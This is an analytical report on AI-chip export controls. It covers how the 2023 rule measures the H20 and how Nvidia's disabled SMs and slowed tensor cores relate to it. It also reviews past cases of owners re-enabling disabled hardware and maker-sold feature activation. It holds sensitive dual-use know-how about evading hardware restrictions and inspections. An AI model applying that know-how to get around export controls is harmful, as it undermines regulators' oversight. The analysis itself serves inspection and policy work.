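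DeepSeek left the restriction in place and, like Xing with the mining card, arranged the work so that the restriction mattered less. A limit on one part of a chip can lose much of its effect this way, and an inspector who checked the fuses and firmware would find nothing changed.

Some of the weaknesses DeepSeek found in the H800 are unrelated to export rules. When the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the results, it keeps only about 14 bits of each sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek attributes this to the design of the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100. DeepSeek worked around the problem by moving partial sums to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 terms. An inspector with only an H800 could mistake such a flaw for a deliberate restriction, and would need an H100 for comparison.

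### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of other chips almost as useful for training AI models as those it already controlled. It removed the link threshold from the entry for AI chips, so exporters could no longer avoid that entry by selling chips with slower links. (In one reply to public comments, the Bureau wrote that it had kept this threshold, but the published entry does not contain it.) The Bureau replaced the old test with two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

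The technical notes define the first as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-adds, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second at its theoretical peak. Each counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, for example, with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If its TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

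Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100 server module, but this figure assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the matrices. The notes count only the speed for full matrices, which is 989.4 trillion operations per second, so the H100's TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800.

As with link speeds under the 2022 rule, exporters take the TPP figure from the manufacturer's highest published claim. Using a theoretical peak avoids arguments about test conditions, which can affect results considerably. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* found that the H800's matrix units ran more slowly when the matrices contained random values, and warns users to take the card's power limit into account. But the published figure describes the chip as the maker configured it for sale, so TPP in effect measures enabled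 capability.

The second measure is

performance density = TPP / applicable die area,

with the area in square millimetres. The Bureau added it because a buyer could otherwise get round a limit on TPP by combining many small chips, each of them below the limit. The H100's performance density is 15,830 / 814 = 19.4.

The rule defines two groups of data-centre chips. A chip belongs to the upper group if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China, which the Bureau normally refuses. A chip below those thresholds belongs to the lower group if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Exporters can ship these chips to China without a licence if they notify the Bureau and the government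 does not object within 25 days.

The H100 and the H800 are both far inside the upper group. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its speed with 8-bit numbers, 296 trillion, gives the same result. Because its TPP is above 1,600, its performance density must also be below 3.2, and it is 2,368 / 814 = 2.9. Nvidia could therefore export the H20 without a licence or a notification under these thresholds.

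Nvidia left itself almost no margin. At 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148, the chip's TPP would have been 2,400, putting it in the lower group. The rule also gave Nvidia a reason to slow the H20's 64-bit arithmetic. The H100's matrix units perform 66.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second. At the same speed per SM, the H20's 78 SMs would perform 39.5 trillion, and 39.5 × 64 = 2,530, which is over the limit. Nvidia reduced the H20's 64-bit speed to 1 trillion operations per second, a much larger cut than the rule required.

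### Disabled silicon counts towards the area

The H20's performance density depends on how much of its die counts as applicable area under the rule. That area "includes all die area of logic dies" made with non-planar transistors, the raised type used in the GH100 and other recent chips. The note makes no deduction for disabled circuits, so the H20's 66 disabled SMs count towards its area although they add nothing to its TPP.

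Whether the dark SMs count towards the H20's area can decide whether the chip reaches the density limit of 3.2. With a TPP of 2,368, it reaches the limit if its area is 2,368 / 3.2 = 740 square millimetres or less. The die is 74 square millimetres larger than that, so excluding the dark SMs would bring the chip to the limit if each occupies at least about 1.1 square millimetres. They are that large if the 144 SMs together fill more than a fifth of the die. If the SMs fill half of it, as in the earlier yield example, the dark ones take up about 187 square millimetres. Excluding them would give an area of 627 square millimetres and a density of 3.8, well over the limit.

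A purpose-built chip with 78 SMs and the H20's speed would therefore have fallen under the export rule, despite having no disabled SMs. The H20 did not, although it has 66 disabled SMs that someone might one day switch on. If the Bureau wanted to discourage hidden capability, the area note works against that goal.

The note makes sense for the Bureau's stated aim of stopping buyers from combining many weaker chips. A buyer needs about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100, or more than 5,400 square millimetres of advanced silicon. Each H20 uses a die that could have become an H100, or come close, and someone has to pay for that die. A density limit therefore makes it expensive to build up computing power from chips below the TPP threshold. As long as the disabled parts of a die stay disabled, their presence does not matter for this purpose.

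The entry for AI chips doesn't address whether a disabled capability could be turned back on. The 2022 rule covered links that were "programmable to have" a higher speed, but the Bureau dropped this phrase together with the link threshold. The same regulations treat dormant features more strictly in the entry for encryption products, 5A002, which covers a capability that is usable, has been activated, or could be activated by any means other than a secure cryptographic procedure. Exporters must also provide details on request so that officials can check. The Bureau did not apply this approach to computing power.

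An inspector can measure the die area with a caliper or a microscope, and later changes to the fuses or firmware won't alter it. The speed in the numerator is harder to verify because it depends on those settings.

### What the missing SMs don't explain

Disabled SMs explain only part of the H20's lower speed. The H100 server module performs 989 trillion operations per second with 132 SMs, so the H20's 78 SMs would perform about 585 trillion at the same speed per SM. The H20 is listed at 148 trillion, roughly a quarter of that.

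A lower clock speed can't account for this, because it would slow all kinds of arithmetic equally. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 is listed at 44 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 66.9 trillion. Scaling the H100's figure down to 78 SMs gives 39.5 trillion, so the H20's listed speed per SM is about 11% higher. Nvidia may have assumed a higher clock speed for the H20, or one of the second-hand figures may be wrong. Either way, the large extra cut must be in the tensor cores. A commenter on a Tom's Hardware article came to a similar conclusion from the published speeds.

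Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how it made the cut, but the size of the cut suggests two possible methods. The ratio of 585 to 148 is 3.95, close to 4, and each SM has four tensor cores. Nvidia could have disabled three of the four in every SM, or left all four running at a quarter of their normal rate. A fuse or firmware could hold either setting.

Disabling SMs alone would have been simpler, but to stay below a TPP of 2,400, Nvidia could have kept only about 20 at full speed. That would have reduced ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to around 10 trillion operations per second, and so few SMs might not have been able to use all of the chip's fast memory. By slowing the tensor cores instead, Nvidia kept more of the performance that the rule does not measure. Wccftech lists the H20 with 96 GB of memory at 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second.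 The H100 server module has 80 GB at about 3.35 terabytes per second. When a language model generates text for a few users at a time, its speed depends mostly on memory, so the H20 could equal or beat the H100 at this work.

General benchmarks can understate the cut in matrix speed. In the Geekbench comparison that Wccftech reported, the H20 scored 28% lower than the fastest H100, though its matrix speed is 85% lower. This is probably because the benchmark relies on ordinary arithmetic, which Nvidia did not reduce. To find out whether a chip is suitable for training AI models, an inspector would have to test matrix multiplication specifically.

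The table shows what an owner would gain by removing each restriction, assuming the H100's clock speed and 132 usable SMs.

| Configuration | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 as sold: 78 SMs, slow tensor cores | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 |
| 132 SMs, slow tensor cores | 250 | 4,007 | 4.9 |
| 78 SMs, normal tensor cores | 585 | 9,354 | 11.5 |
| 132 SMs, normal tensor cores | 989 | 15,830 | 19.4 |

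Restoring the SMs alone would raise the speed by 69%. Restoring the tensor cores alone would multiply it by almost four and put the chip at nearly twice the upper threshold of 4,800. The reduced SM count is therefore the smaller of the two restrictions, though it gets most of the attention because it is easy to read from software. The last row is a theoretical peak. Nvidia rates the H20 for 400 watts and the H100 server module for 700, so an unlocked H20 might have to slow down under a heavy load unless its owner also raised the power limit and improved the cooling.

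An inspector who counted 144 SMs in a photograph and assumed normal tensor cores would calculate an even higher TPP of about 17,300, more than seven times the H20's value under the export rule. Whether a particular H20 could come near this depends first on whether its disabled SMs work.

### How many of the disabled SMs work

An H100 server module needs 132 working SMs, so a die can have up to 12 defective ones and still qualify. If the dies used in H20s had too many defective SMs for the H100, each must have had more than 12. The yield formula gives a rough estimate of how often a die has that many.

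Suppose that the factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, somewhat better than the 0.15 used earlier. A GH100 die then has 0.1 × 8.14 = 0.81 defects on average, and exp(−0.81), or 44%, of the dies have none at all. Suppose also that SMs fill half of the die and that each defect in that half ruins one pair. The average number of such defects, m, is then 0.41. If defects fall at random, the probability that a die has exactly n of them is

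P(n) = exp(−m) × mⁿ / n!

A die with more than 12 bad SMs has at least seven bad pairs, which takes at least seven defects. Adding up P(n) from n = 7 onwards gives about 0.00000026, or about one die in four million.

This is too optimistic, since defects cluster. With the clustering formula from earlier and α = 2, the share rises a hundredfold, to about one die in 37,000. A more pessimistic estimate uses the higher density of 0.15 and assumes that every defect on the die hits an SM. Even then, only about one die in 170 (0.6%) would have seven or more defects. Manufacturing defects would therefore leave very few dies with too many faulty SMs for the H100 but enough working ones for the H20.

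On the first set of assumptions, the average die has fewer than one bad SM. About 65 of the 66 SMs that Nvidia disabled on a typical H20 would then be free of defects.

The formula does not cover SMs that are too slow or leak too much current. A leaky die might exceed its power limit with 132 SMs running but stay within it with 78, and the H20's rating of 400 watts would suit such a die. Nvidia knows how often this happens, and perhaps its manufacturer, TSMC, does too, but neither seems to publish the numbers. Slow SMs are a less likely explanation than leaky ones, because the H20's speed in ordinary arithmetic implies a clock at least as fast as the H100's.

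Faults outside the SMs, in the memory controllers or the links, could also disqualify a die from becoming an H100. But the H20 needs those parts too. It has the H100's full link speed, and it appears to have six working memory stacks where the H100 has five. The H100's 80 GB is 16 GB per stack, so six stacks would hold the H20's 96 GB. The two chips' memory speeds are also in a ratio of six to five. A die with one broken memory controller could therefore still become an H100 but probably not an H20.

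The formula can be checked against real chips that use an older die, the GA100. On the ten mining cards that Kate modified, between 2% and 6% of the SMs did not work. That is more than expected from defects alone, perhaps because the count includes slow or leaky SMs. If the same percentages applied to the GH100, an H20 die would have between 135 and 142 working SMs, enough for an H100. Ten cards with an older die are weak evidence, but they support the same conclusion as the formula.

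### What sales figures could reveal

The number of H20s that Nvidia sells contains information about the dies inside them. Let s be the share of all usable GH100 dies that Nvidia turns into H20s, and r the share that are good enough for an H20 but not for an H100. Even if Nvidia uses every one of these rejects for the H20, they can supply only a fraction r / s of the chips. The rest must come from dies that could have been H100s, so their share is at least

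1 − r / s.

For example, if Nvidia made 10% of its usable dies into H20s and 2% of the dies were rejects of this kind, at least 80% of H20s would contain a die fit for an H100. If the reject share r were 0.6%, the pessimistic figure for SM defects, at least 94% would.

The value of s is not public, but Tom's Hardware reported that H20 sales in China were growing by 50% every quarter, which would mean a fivefold increase in a year. The supply of rejects grows only if Nvidia makes more dies or if a larger share of them fail. If H20 sales grew faster than sales of the rest of the GH100 family, Nvidia must eventually have used good dies to meet the demand.

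Stored dies complicate the calculation. Nvidia had been making GH100 dies for well over a year before the 2023 rule, so early H20s could have come from a store of rejects like the one described in its patent text. Nvidia would have needed to keep those dies unpackaged, because finished H100 packages have only five memory stacks. The store would run out as sales grew.

An inspector with access to Nvidia's production records wouldn't need sales figures. If the wafer-test file for an H20 die lists which SMs passed, it shows how many worked before Nvidia disabled any. Final-test records would add the speed and power measurements that the yield formula leaves out. Sales figures are weaker evidence, but a government could obtain them without Nvidia's cooperation, for instance from customs data.

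The safer assumption for an inspector is that nearly all of an H20's disabled SMs work. The evidence above doesn't prove this for any single chip, but it does mean that anyone who claims the disabled SMs are broken needs to provide evidence.

### Whether firmware could bring them back

Some people assume that SMs Nvidia has disabled with fuses can never be re-enabled. For example, a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia has disabled SMs at the die level for many years and that flashing a new vBIOS, the firmware stored on a graphics card, does not unlock them. The commenter gave no evidence, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained how it disables SMs on the H20.

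The mining card is the best evidence for the claim. The hobbyists' software overrode many of the card's restrictions but left all 58 disabled SMs off, even though its users would have had good reason to want them. The claim also holds for any chip whose registers can't cancel a fuse. On other chips, an owner would still need firmware that passes the chip's authenticity check.

But the claim covers only firmware, and Kate's physical attack on the fuses re-enabled most of the same card's disabled SMs. The GH100 is a newer design, and Nvidia may have fixed that weakness. Nobody seems to have published a successful attack on an H20, but that is only mildly reassuring, because the mining card had been on sale for more than four years before anyone unlocked its SMs.

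The H20's slowed tensor cores are a greater worry than its missing SMs, because removing that one restriction would almost quadruple the chip's speed. Software could lift the mining card's limits on arithmetic. If Nvidia restricts the H20's tensor cores in a similar way, an owner might bypass the restriction without restoring any SMs. That approach would probably fail if Nvidia instead used fuses to disable three of the four tensor cores in each SM. The published speeds are equally consistent with both possibilities.

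Nvidia is much better placed than any owner to restore disabled SMs. It can sign firmware that its chips will accept, it knows what each fuse controls, and it may have built in an override for its own testing. Hobbyists' failure to restore SMs through software therefore doesn't show that Nvidia couldn't do it with an update. To find out, an inspector would need the circuit design, in particular the part that shows whether any register can override the fuses.

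## Consumer chips whose owners switched disabled parts back on

Owners of consumer chips have been switching disabled parts back on for more than twenty years. In an early case, some owners turned the Radeon 9500, a graphics card from 2002, into the more expensive 9700. The best-documented later cases are AMD's Phenom II processors, AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card and Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with the GeForce RTX 3060. Owners got past these restrictions with firmware, a driver or a motherboard setting, without altering the die. On many newer graphics cards, the same approach has raised the speed but left the disabled processors off.

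### The Phenom II's missing cores

AMD sold Phenom II desktop processors with four, three or two cores, each able to run a program independently. The three-core X3 and two-core X2 used the same die as the four-core X4. On 23 February 2009, TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 Can be Unlocked to Phenom II X4?* (2009) reported that a Korean enthusiast had switched on an X3's fourth core using Advanced Clock Calibration, a motherboard feature that AMD had introduced to help owners run processors above their rated speed. A day later, TechPowerUp (2009) wrote that other users had repeated the result and that motherboard makers had had some success in their own tests.

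Nobody outside AMD seems to have known why this worked. AMD had said that the feature did nothing for the Phenom II. ASRock and Biostar, two motherboard makers that advertised the unlocking, could not explain it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II*. The leading theory was that the setting made the processor more tolerant of errors, so a rejected core could run.

About a third of the chips ASRock had tried ran reliably with the extra core, about a third ran unreliably with it, and on the rest the core never came on. A buyer therefore had roughly one chance in three of getting a sound four-core processor. The reviewer at Tom's Hardware bought two chips and recovered 2 megabytes of cache memory on one, but could not enable a fourth core on the other. Neither the chip's revision nor its production date predicted the outcome.

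A core in the unreliable group may have failed the maker's test by only a small margin, for instance because it makes errors at the rated speed when hot. If an owner switches such a core on, the computer lists it and it handles light work, but it crashes or miscalculates under a heavy load. TechPowerUp's *Easy guide to unlock AMD Phenom II CPU* reports that two of four chips ran stably, and that one chip with a marginal core passed a stress test only after the user slowed the chip's link to the rest of the computer.

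Restored cores that worked were fully functional. In *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555*, Shimpi (2010) switched on both disabled cores of a $99 two-core chip. Its speed in the two stages of a video-encoding test rose by 56% and 94%, bringing it close to AMD's fastest four-core model. The highest clock speed it could reach without extra voltage fell from 3.8 to 3.6 gigahertz, a small loss compared with the gain from doubling the cores.

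Shimpi also explained why the odds that a disabled core worked probably improved over time. AMD first disabled cores because many dies had bad ones. As yields rose, fewer dies had bad cores, but customers still wanted the cheap two-core chip, so AMD had to disable good cores to make it. The same may have happened with the H20 as its sales grew.

AMD told Tom's Hardware that the publicity was good for sales and that it had no plans to stop unlocking. Meanwhile, one motherboard maker said AMD was pressing it to issue new firmware without the loophole. AMD then left the feature out of its next motherboard chipset, but Tom's Hardware's *Meet Zosma* describes how board makers brought unlocking back by other means. AMD couldn't completely prevent unlocking because the control was in motherboards that other companies made and customers already owned.

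Because unlocking depends on the motherboard, the same Phenom II could run four cores in its owner's computer and only three in an inspector's test machine with a different motherboard. The inspector could not tell from the chip itself that the owner had been using the fourth.

### The Radeon HD 6950

AMD introduced the Radeon HD 6950 and the faster HD 6970 in December 2010. Both use the same die, which has 1,536 arithmetic units called shaders. *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod* (W1zzard, 2010) explains that AMD could disable shaders by blowing fuses on the die or its package, or have the card's firmware disable further shaders at start-up. AMD usually blew fuses for cards on sale and used the firmware method mostly for engineering samples and review cards, but the first HD 6950s in the shops had it too. Owners who loaded the HD 6970's firmware onto these cards got all 1,536 shaders. With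 the clock speeds also raised to match, the card performed about as well as an HD 6970.

W1zzard collected reports from owners until the following March. Of 696 cards, 672 (97%) unlocked and worked, 23 unlocked but drew faulty images, and one did not unlock. Selective reporting can hardly explain this result. Even if owners who succeeded were more likely to report, about 650 owners with failures would have had to stay silent for the true success rate to be only half. On these early cards, AMD was evidently disabling working shaders, whereas many of the Phenom II's disabled cores had real faults.

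The new firmware left the card's old power limit in place, and the card slowed down in a demanding test at 202 watts. When W1zzard raised that limit by 20% in the driver, the card drew 252 watts, 27 watts above its specification, and ran considerably faster.

Later HD 6950s were harder to unlock. When jijoslin (2011) asked on a forum in July whether the method still worked, another user replied that it now worked only on some cards. In September, elgrandeburro's *Successfully Unlocked* reported a success with a later Sapphire model but noted that most owners of that model had failed. Vortez's *MSI R6950 Twin Frozr III Power Edition Unlocking* suggested that AMD had begun to cut connections on the die with a laser. Forum users were repeating this as fact by February 2012, but none of these sources includes a photograph of a cut or a statement from AMD, and AMD may instead have returned to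 its usual fuses.

AMD's R9 Fury, a 2015 card with 56 of its 64 compute units enabled, shows the two kinds of lock more clearly. (A compute unit is AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's SM.) A hobbyist known as tx12 wrote a program that reads the state of each unit's lock from a working card. In an example KitGuru published, software could override the locks on all eight disabled units. A forum post at Tom's Hardware shows another card with the same die and number of enabled units, but its locks were read-only and no firmware change could lift them. Two chips of the same product can therefore differ in whether an owner can reverse the restriction, and in this case software could tell them apart without anyone opening the package.

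### The mining limit on the RTX 3060

The RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, went on sale on 25 February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up such cards. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the driver recognised the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Games ran normally. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes NVIDIA spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo, who wrote that the limit was "not just a driver thing" and depended on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware.

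The handshake was meant to stop owners from installing an altered driver. The card checks for a digital signature that only Nvidia can produce. The limit failed a few weeks later because Nvidia itself had released a driver, version 470.05, that did not enforce it. As far as is known, nobody had forged a signature by then. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* measured over 50 million hashes (guesses at the solution of a mining puzzle) per second with that driver, about the card's full speed.

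Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver had a genuine signature and no expiry date, so owners could keep using it indefinitely. But it ran only on Windows, and most industrial miners used Linux. According to Notebookcheck, it also lifted the limit only on a computer's main graphics card with a display attached. On any other card, the limit returned after a few minutes. The mistake therefore helped a person mining at home much more than a company with racks of cards.

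Nvidia said the driver contained "code used for internal development which removes the hash rate limiter". So the company had a working override from the start, and the handshake accepted it. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia reinstated the limit with a later driver. That summer, Nvidia sold new versions of several cards with a revised limiter, and developers of mining software then worked around it in stages.

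| Date | What happened | Share of full Ethereum mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia sells the RTX 3060 with the limit | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 by mistake | About 100%, in some set-ups |
| August 2021 | Mining software from NiceHash partly lifts the revised limit | About 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash lifts it fully on most cards | About 100% |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash partly lifts a third version, on two newer models | About 90% |

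TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* gives the dates of the 70% and 100% stages, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* covers the last one. A test by the Polish site Benchmark.pl gives NiceHash's figures some independent support. It measured 117 million hashes per second on an RTX 3080 Ti, a faster card with the same limiter, compared with 85–88 million under the partial workaround. But PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that a few RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement.

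The third parties took about fifteen months from the release of the first limited card to unlock the limit fully. They did not have to restore any hardware, because all the card's processors had stayed on. Before the full unlock, some miners had already got round the limit by mining a second currency at the same time, which used the capacity the limiter left idle.

### Units that stayed off

Such signature checks make it hard for owners of newer Nvidia cards to repeat what HD 6950 owners did. Starting with the GeForce 900 series, Nvidia put a security processor called Falcon on its GPUs. It prevents the chip from starting with unauthorised firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023). In August 2023 two hobbyists independently released tools that bypass some of these checks and let owners load almost any GeForce firmware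 onto almost any GeForce card.

If the checks had been the only barrier, owners should soon have switched disabled processors back on once the checks were broken. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* lists only changes to power limits, voltages and fan speeds, and does not mention processors. A reader on TechPowerUp's forum wrote that fuses on the die kept them off, but cited no source. The lack of news reports about re-enabled processors is also only weak evidence that they stayed off.

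Better evidence comes from AMD cards that owners tested with a fuller model's firmware. TechPowerUp found that loading the RX Vega 64's firmware onto an RX Vega 56 restored no shaders. The card got faster because the new firmware raised its top clock speed by 5% and its memory speed by 18%. A bug in the site's own diagnostic program added to the confusion by making it misread these GPUs' registers. HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 With XT BIOS Mod Enables Faster Clocks* reports that an RX 9070 with the RX 9070 XT's firmware still lacks eight compute units, or 512 shaders. Club386's *AMD Radeon RX 9070 BIOS flash mod enables GPU performance boost* reports that the card nevertheless gained up to 25% in synthetic tests. In the formula P = N × k × f, the new firmware raised f without changing N.

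AMD and Nvidia don't appear to have published what they changed. Judging by the read-only locks on some R9 Fury cards, protected circuits probably copy the fuse settings into a register at start-up and then block further changes. On the first HD 6950s, by contrast, the firmware determined the final settings.

However, these tests show only that the better model's ordinary firmware cannot restore the disabled units. A chip could still have a register that restores them but that no ordinary firmware writes to. Owners found such registers on another AMD chip in 2026.

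ASRock's BC-250 mining board uses an AMD chip related to the one in Sony's PlayStation 5. The chip has 40 compute units, but AMD left only 24 enabled. A hobbyist known as duggasco found that a modified driver could restore the other 16 by changing two registers, one that reports how many units exist and one that controls where the hardware sends work. Changing either register alone brings no extra speed, so a program may list 40 units even when some of them aren't computing. Hackaday's *Re-enable All Compute Units on the PS5-like BC-250 Cryptomining Card* (2026) says the restriction is not a permanent fuse, while elektricm's *40 CU Unlock* describes the units as "fused off in firmware". It is unclear where the chip stores its original setting.

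With all 40 units on, a board processed a language model's prompts 1.61 times as fast at the same clock speed, close to the limit of 1.67 set by the number of units. Its power consumption rose from 95 to 125 watts. Tom's Hardware's *ASRock BC-250 used for Steam Machine duty gains third-party hack* reports gains of only 17 to 28% in games, so a gaming benchmark would have greatly understated the added capability for AI.

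Some BC-250s have fewer than 40 good units. On many boards the disabled units occupy the same positions in every group, which suggests that AMD switched them off by a fixed rule. These boards tend to unlock completely. On others the disabled units are scattered, which is consistent with AMD avoiding defects, and some of them show up in the reported count once switched back on but fail under load. Owners can test the units and leave the bad ones off. An inspector could use the pattern in the same way on any chip whose inactive units can be identified, though a regular pattern only makes it more likely that the disabled units work.

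### From one card to a hundred thousand

As with the H20, the failures of hobbyists who had no help from the maker are weak evidence of what the maker could do. Driver 470.05 is the clearest example, because outsiders took until 2022 to match what Nvidia's developers already had in March 2021.

Hobbyists also had little to gain. Unlocking an X3 saved its owner about $55. An organisation with many thousands of H20s could multiply its computing power several times by unlocking them, which would justify paying a team of specialists for years. The absence of a published method for unlocking a chip is therefore weaker evidence of what such an organisation could do than of what hobbyists can do.

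How much harder the work gets with more chips depends on the method. Finding a software flaw takes effort once, and using it on each further chip takes almost none, as the spread of the Nvidia driver showed. A physical attack takes time on every chip. At the upper figure of 48 hours for Kate's method on the CMP 170HX, 100,000 cards would take 200,000 days, or 200 days with a thousand sets of equipment working in parallel. A state could do this, but could not easily keep it secret.

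Faulty units matter more in a large installation. Someone playing a game may put up with an occasional flicker, but one chip that miscalculates can spoil a training run that uses thousands of others. Suppose that one unlocked chip in 1,000 has a fault that testing missed. A run on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would have an 87% chance of including at least one faulty chip (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 2,048). The operator would have to test every chip for a long time. To avoid wasting the chips that failed, the operator would probably switch off their doubtful units, as BC-250 owners do, and accept somewhat less than full-die capability.

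Power and cooling set another limit. In a ten-minute test with all 40 units at 2 gigahertz, a BC-250 reached 107 °C and its output fell by 7%, even with two added fans. At the lower clock speed, 100,000 boards would draw 3 megawatts more than before. An inspector who knew the earlier figure could notice the increase on a data centre's electricity meter.

Inspecting a chip might not reveal that its owner had switched disabled parts back on. Changed firmware stays in memory on the card, where an inspector can compare it with the maker's version. The BC-250's extra units, however, depend on the driver and are disabled again when the computer starts with the standard one. An inspector who removed the board and tested it elsewhere with the standard driver would find only 24 units. To detect the change, the inspector would have to examine the operator's own computers while they ran their usual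 software, and make sure that nobody had restarted them with a different driver beforehand.

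## Features that the maker can activate after sale

Some makers re-enable disabled hardware as a paid upgrade. The customer buys a machine with some working circuits switched off, and can later pay for a code or file that switches some of them on. IBM has sold servers and mainframes this way since the early 2000s. Intel tried it twice, with cheap desktop and laptop chips from 2010 and later with Xeon server chips, and has apparently dropped both schemes.

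The maker designs the hardware so that someone it authorises can change which parts are enabled. These upgrades therefore don't depend on a flaw in the chip, unlike the unlocks that owners found for themselves.

### IBM's inactive processors

IBM calls this practice capacity on demand. Its *Capacity Upgrade on Demand processor cores and memory units* describes servers that come with inactive cores and memory, which customers can't use until they activate them. In an example from IT Jungle's *Admin Alert* (2012), a customer buys a Power 720 server with eight processors and activates only five. IBM let such customers try the others free for 30 days and charged an activation fee to keep using them.

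To activate a core permanently, the customer pays for it and enters the server's type and serial number on an IBM website, which displays a code, according to IBM's *Activating Capacity Upgrade on Demand*. The customer types this code, which is unique to the server, into the management console, and the core becomes available without a restart. If the customer orders extra cores with a new server, IBM enters the codes before shipping it, according to IBM's *Ordering Capacity Upgrade on Demand activation features*.

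IBM also sells capacity for limited periods. According to a technical guide from IBM, users of its z990 mainframe could temporarily turn on processors they did not own when demand peaked. IBM's *Utility Capacity on Demand enablement code* describes a code that lets a customer use inactive cores for 365 days of operation, after which the customer needs a new code. IBM still offers both permanent and temporary upgrades for its z17 mainframe, according to its *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025).

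IBM's inactive processors almost certainly work, because IBM hopes to sell them later. In two older servers, the p5-590 and p5-595, they also served as spares. When the server detected that an active processor was about to fail, it tried to switch on an inactive one, according to a manual on ManualsLib. An inspector could safely assume that nearly all the inactive cores in an IBM server work, but can only estimate how many of an H20's disabled SMs do.

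### The Intel Upgrade Service

In September 2010 Intel began selling a $50 upgrade for the Pentium G6951, a low-cost desktop processor. Goodhead (2010), in *Intel release CPU upgrade cards*, reported that the extra features were already on the die but disabled. The buyer entered a code into an Intel program, which increased the cache memory from 3 to 4 megabytes and turned on hyper-threading, a feature that lets each core work on two tasks at once. The Register (2010) described the scheme as a pilot with a few computer makers in four countries.

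Intel extended its Upgrade Service to more models in 2011, and for these the upgrade code mainly raised the clock speed. For example, WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* lists a Pentium G622 that went from 2.6 to 3.2 gigahertz, a gain of 23%, with no change to its cache. In the formula P = N × k × f, only f changed. Because this extra performance did not come from disabled circuits, an inspector looking for them would have missed it.

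Intel's server checked each code. According to WikiChip, the upgrade belonged to the motherboard rather than the processor, and the board probably stored it with its firmware. If so, an inspector who tested the processor in a different computer would have measured only its original speed, as with the Phenom II. Intel ended the service in 2011 according to some accounts, but in 2013 according to WikiChip.

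### Intel On Demand

Intel stored the licence on the chip itself in its fourth generation of Xeon Scalable server processors. It first called the scheme Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. In *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, Box (2022), the Intel engineer who submitted a Linux driver, called it a "post manufacturing mechanism" for activating additional features.

Each processor has a 64-bit serial number, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), which software can read. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how to buy an upgrade for a Lenovo server. The customer orders a feature, receives an authorisation code by email, and enters it on a Lenovo website with the PPIN and the server's serial number. The website then generates an activation key, which is a file for that one processor.

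The processor accepts the file only if it has a valid digital signature. Producing a signature requires a private key, while checking one requires only the matching public key. The Linux kernel (2022) documentation describes the installation in two steps. Software first writes a certificate to the processor's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. It then writes the licence to the same memory, and the hardware uses the certificate to check the licence. If the licence passes, the processor updates its configuration.

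Each licence records its own ID number, the PPIN of the processor it applies to, a code for each group of features to enable, and whether the customer has paid once or pays by use (Intel, 2022). Intel calls these groups "fuse bundles" in its documentation, which suggests that a licence changes settings that fuses would otherwise fix.

A new feature becomes fully active only after the operator switches the server's power off and on. The Linux kernel documentation describes a signature check when software installs the licence, but not another check at each start-up. If the processor doesn't recheck the stored licence, someone who could write directly to the memory holding it would not need a signature to activate a feature.

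The operator can then read back a state certificate, which lists the licences currently on the processor. A separate meter certificate records how much customers have used the features that are billed by use. Intel also describes a way to verify these certificates, in which another system sends the processor a challenge, and the processor proves its identity and returns a digital fingerprint of the memory where it keeps each certificate. An inspector who trusts Intel's hardware and firmware could use this to find out which features are enabled without opening the package.

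Intel On Demand covered a narrow set of features. Intel and Lenovo list circuits that encrypt, compress and move data, distribute work between cores and speed up databases. Customers could also buy a larger protected memory area and, on the fifth generation, software-managed storage drives. None of these adds cores or speeds up matrix arithmetic. Intel On Demand therefore shows that a maker can activate hardware by licence after sale, but is not an example of a maker releasing hidden AI computing power.

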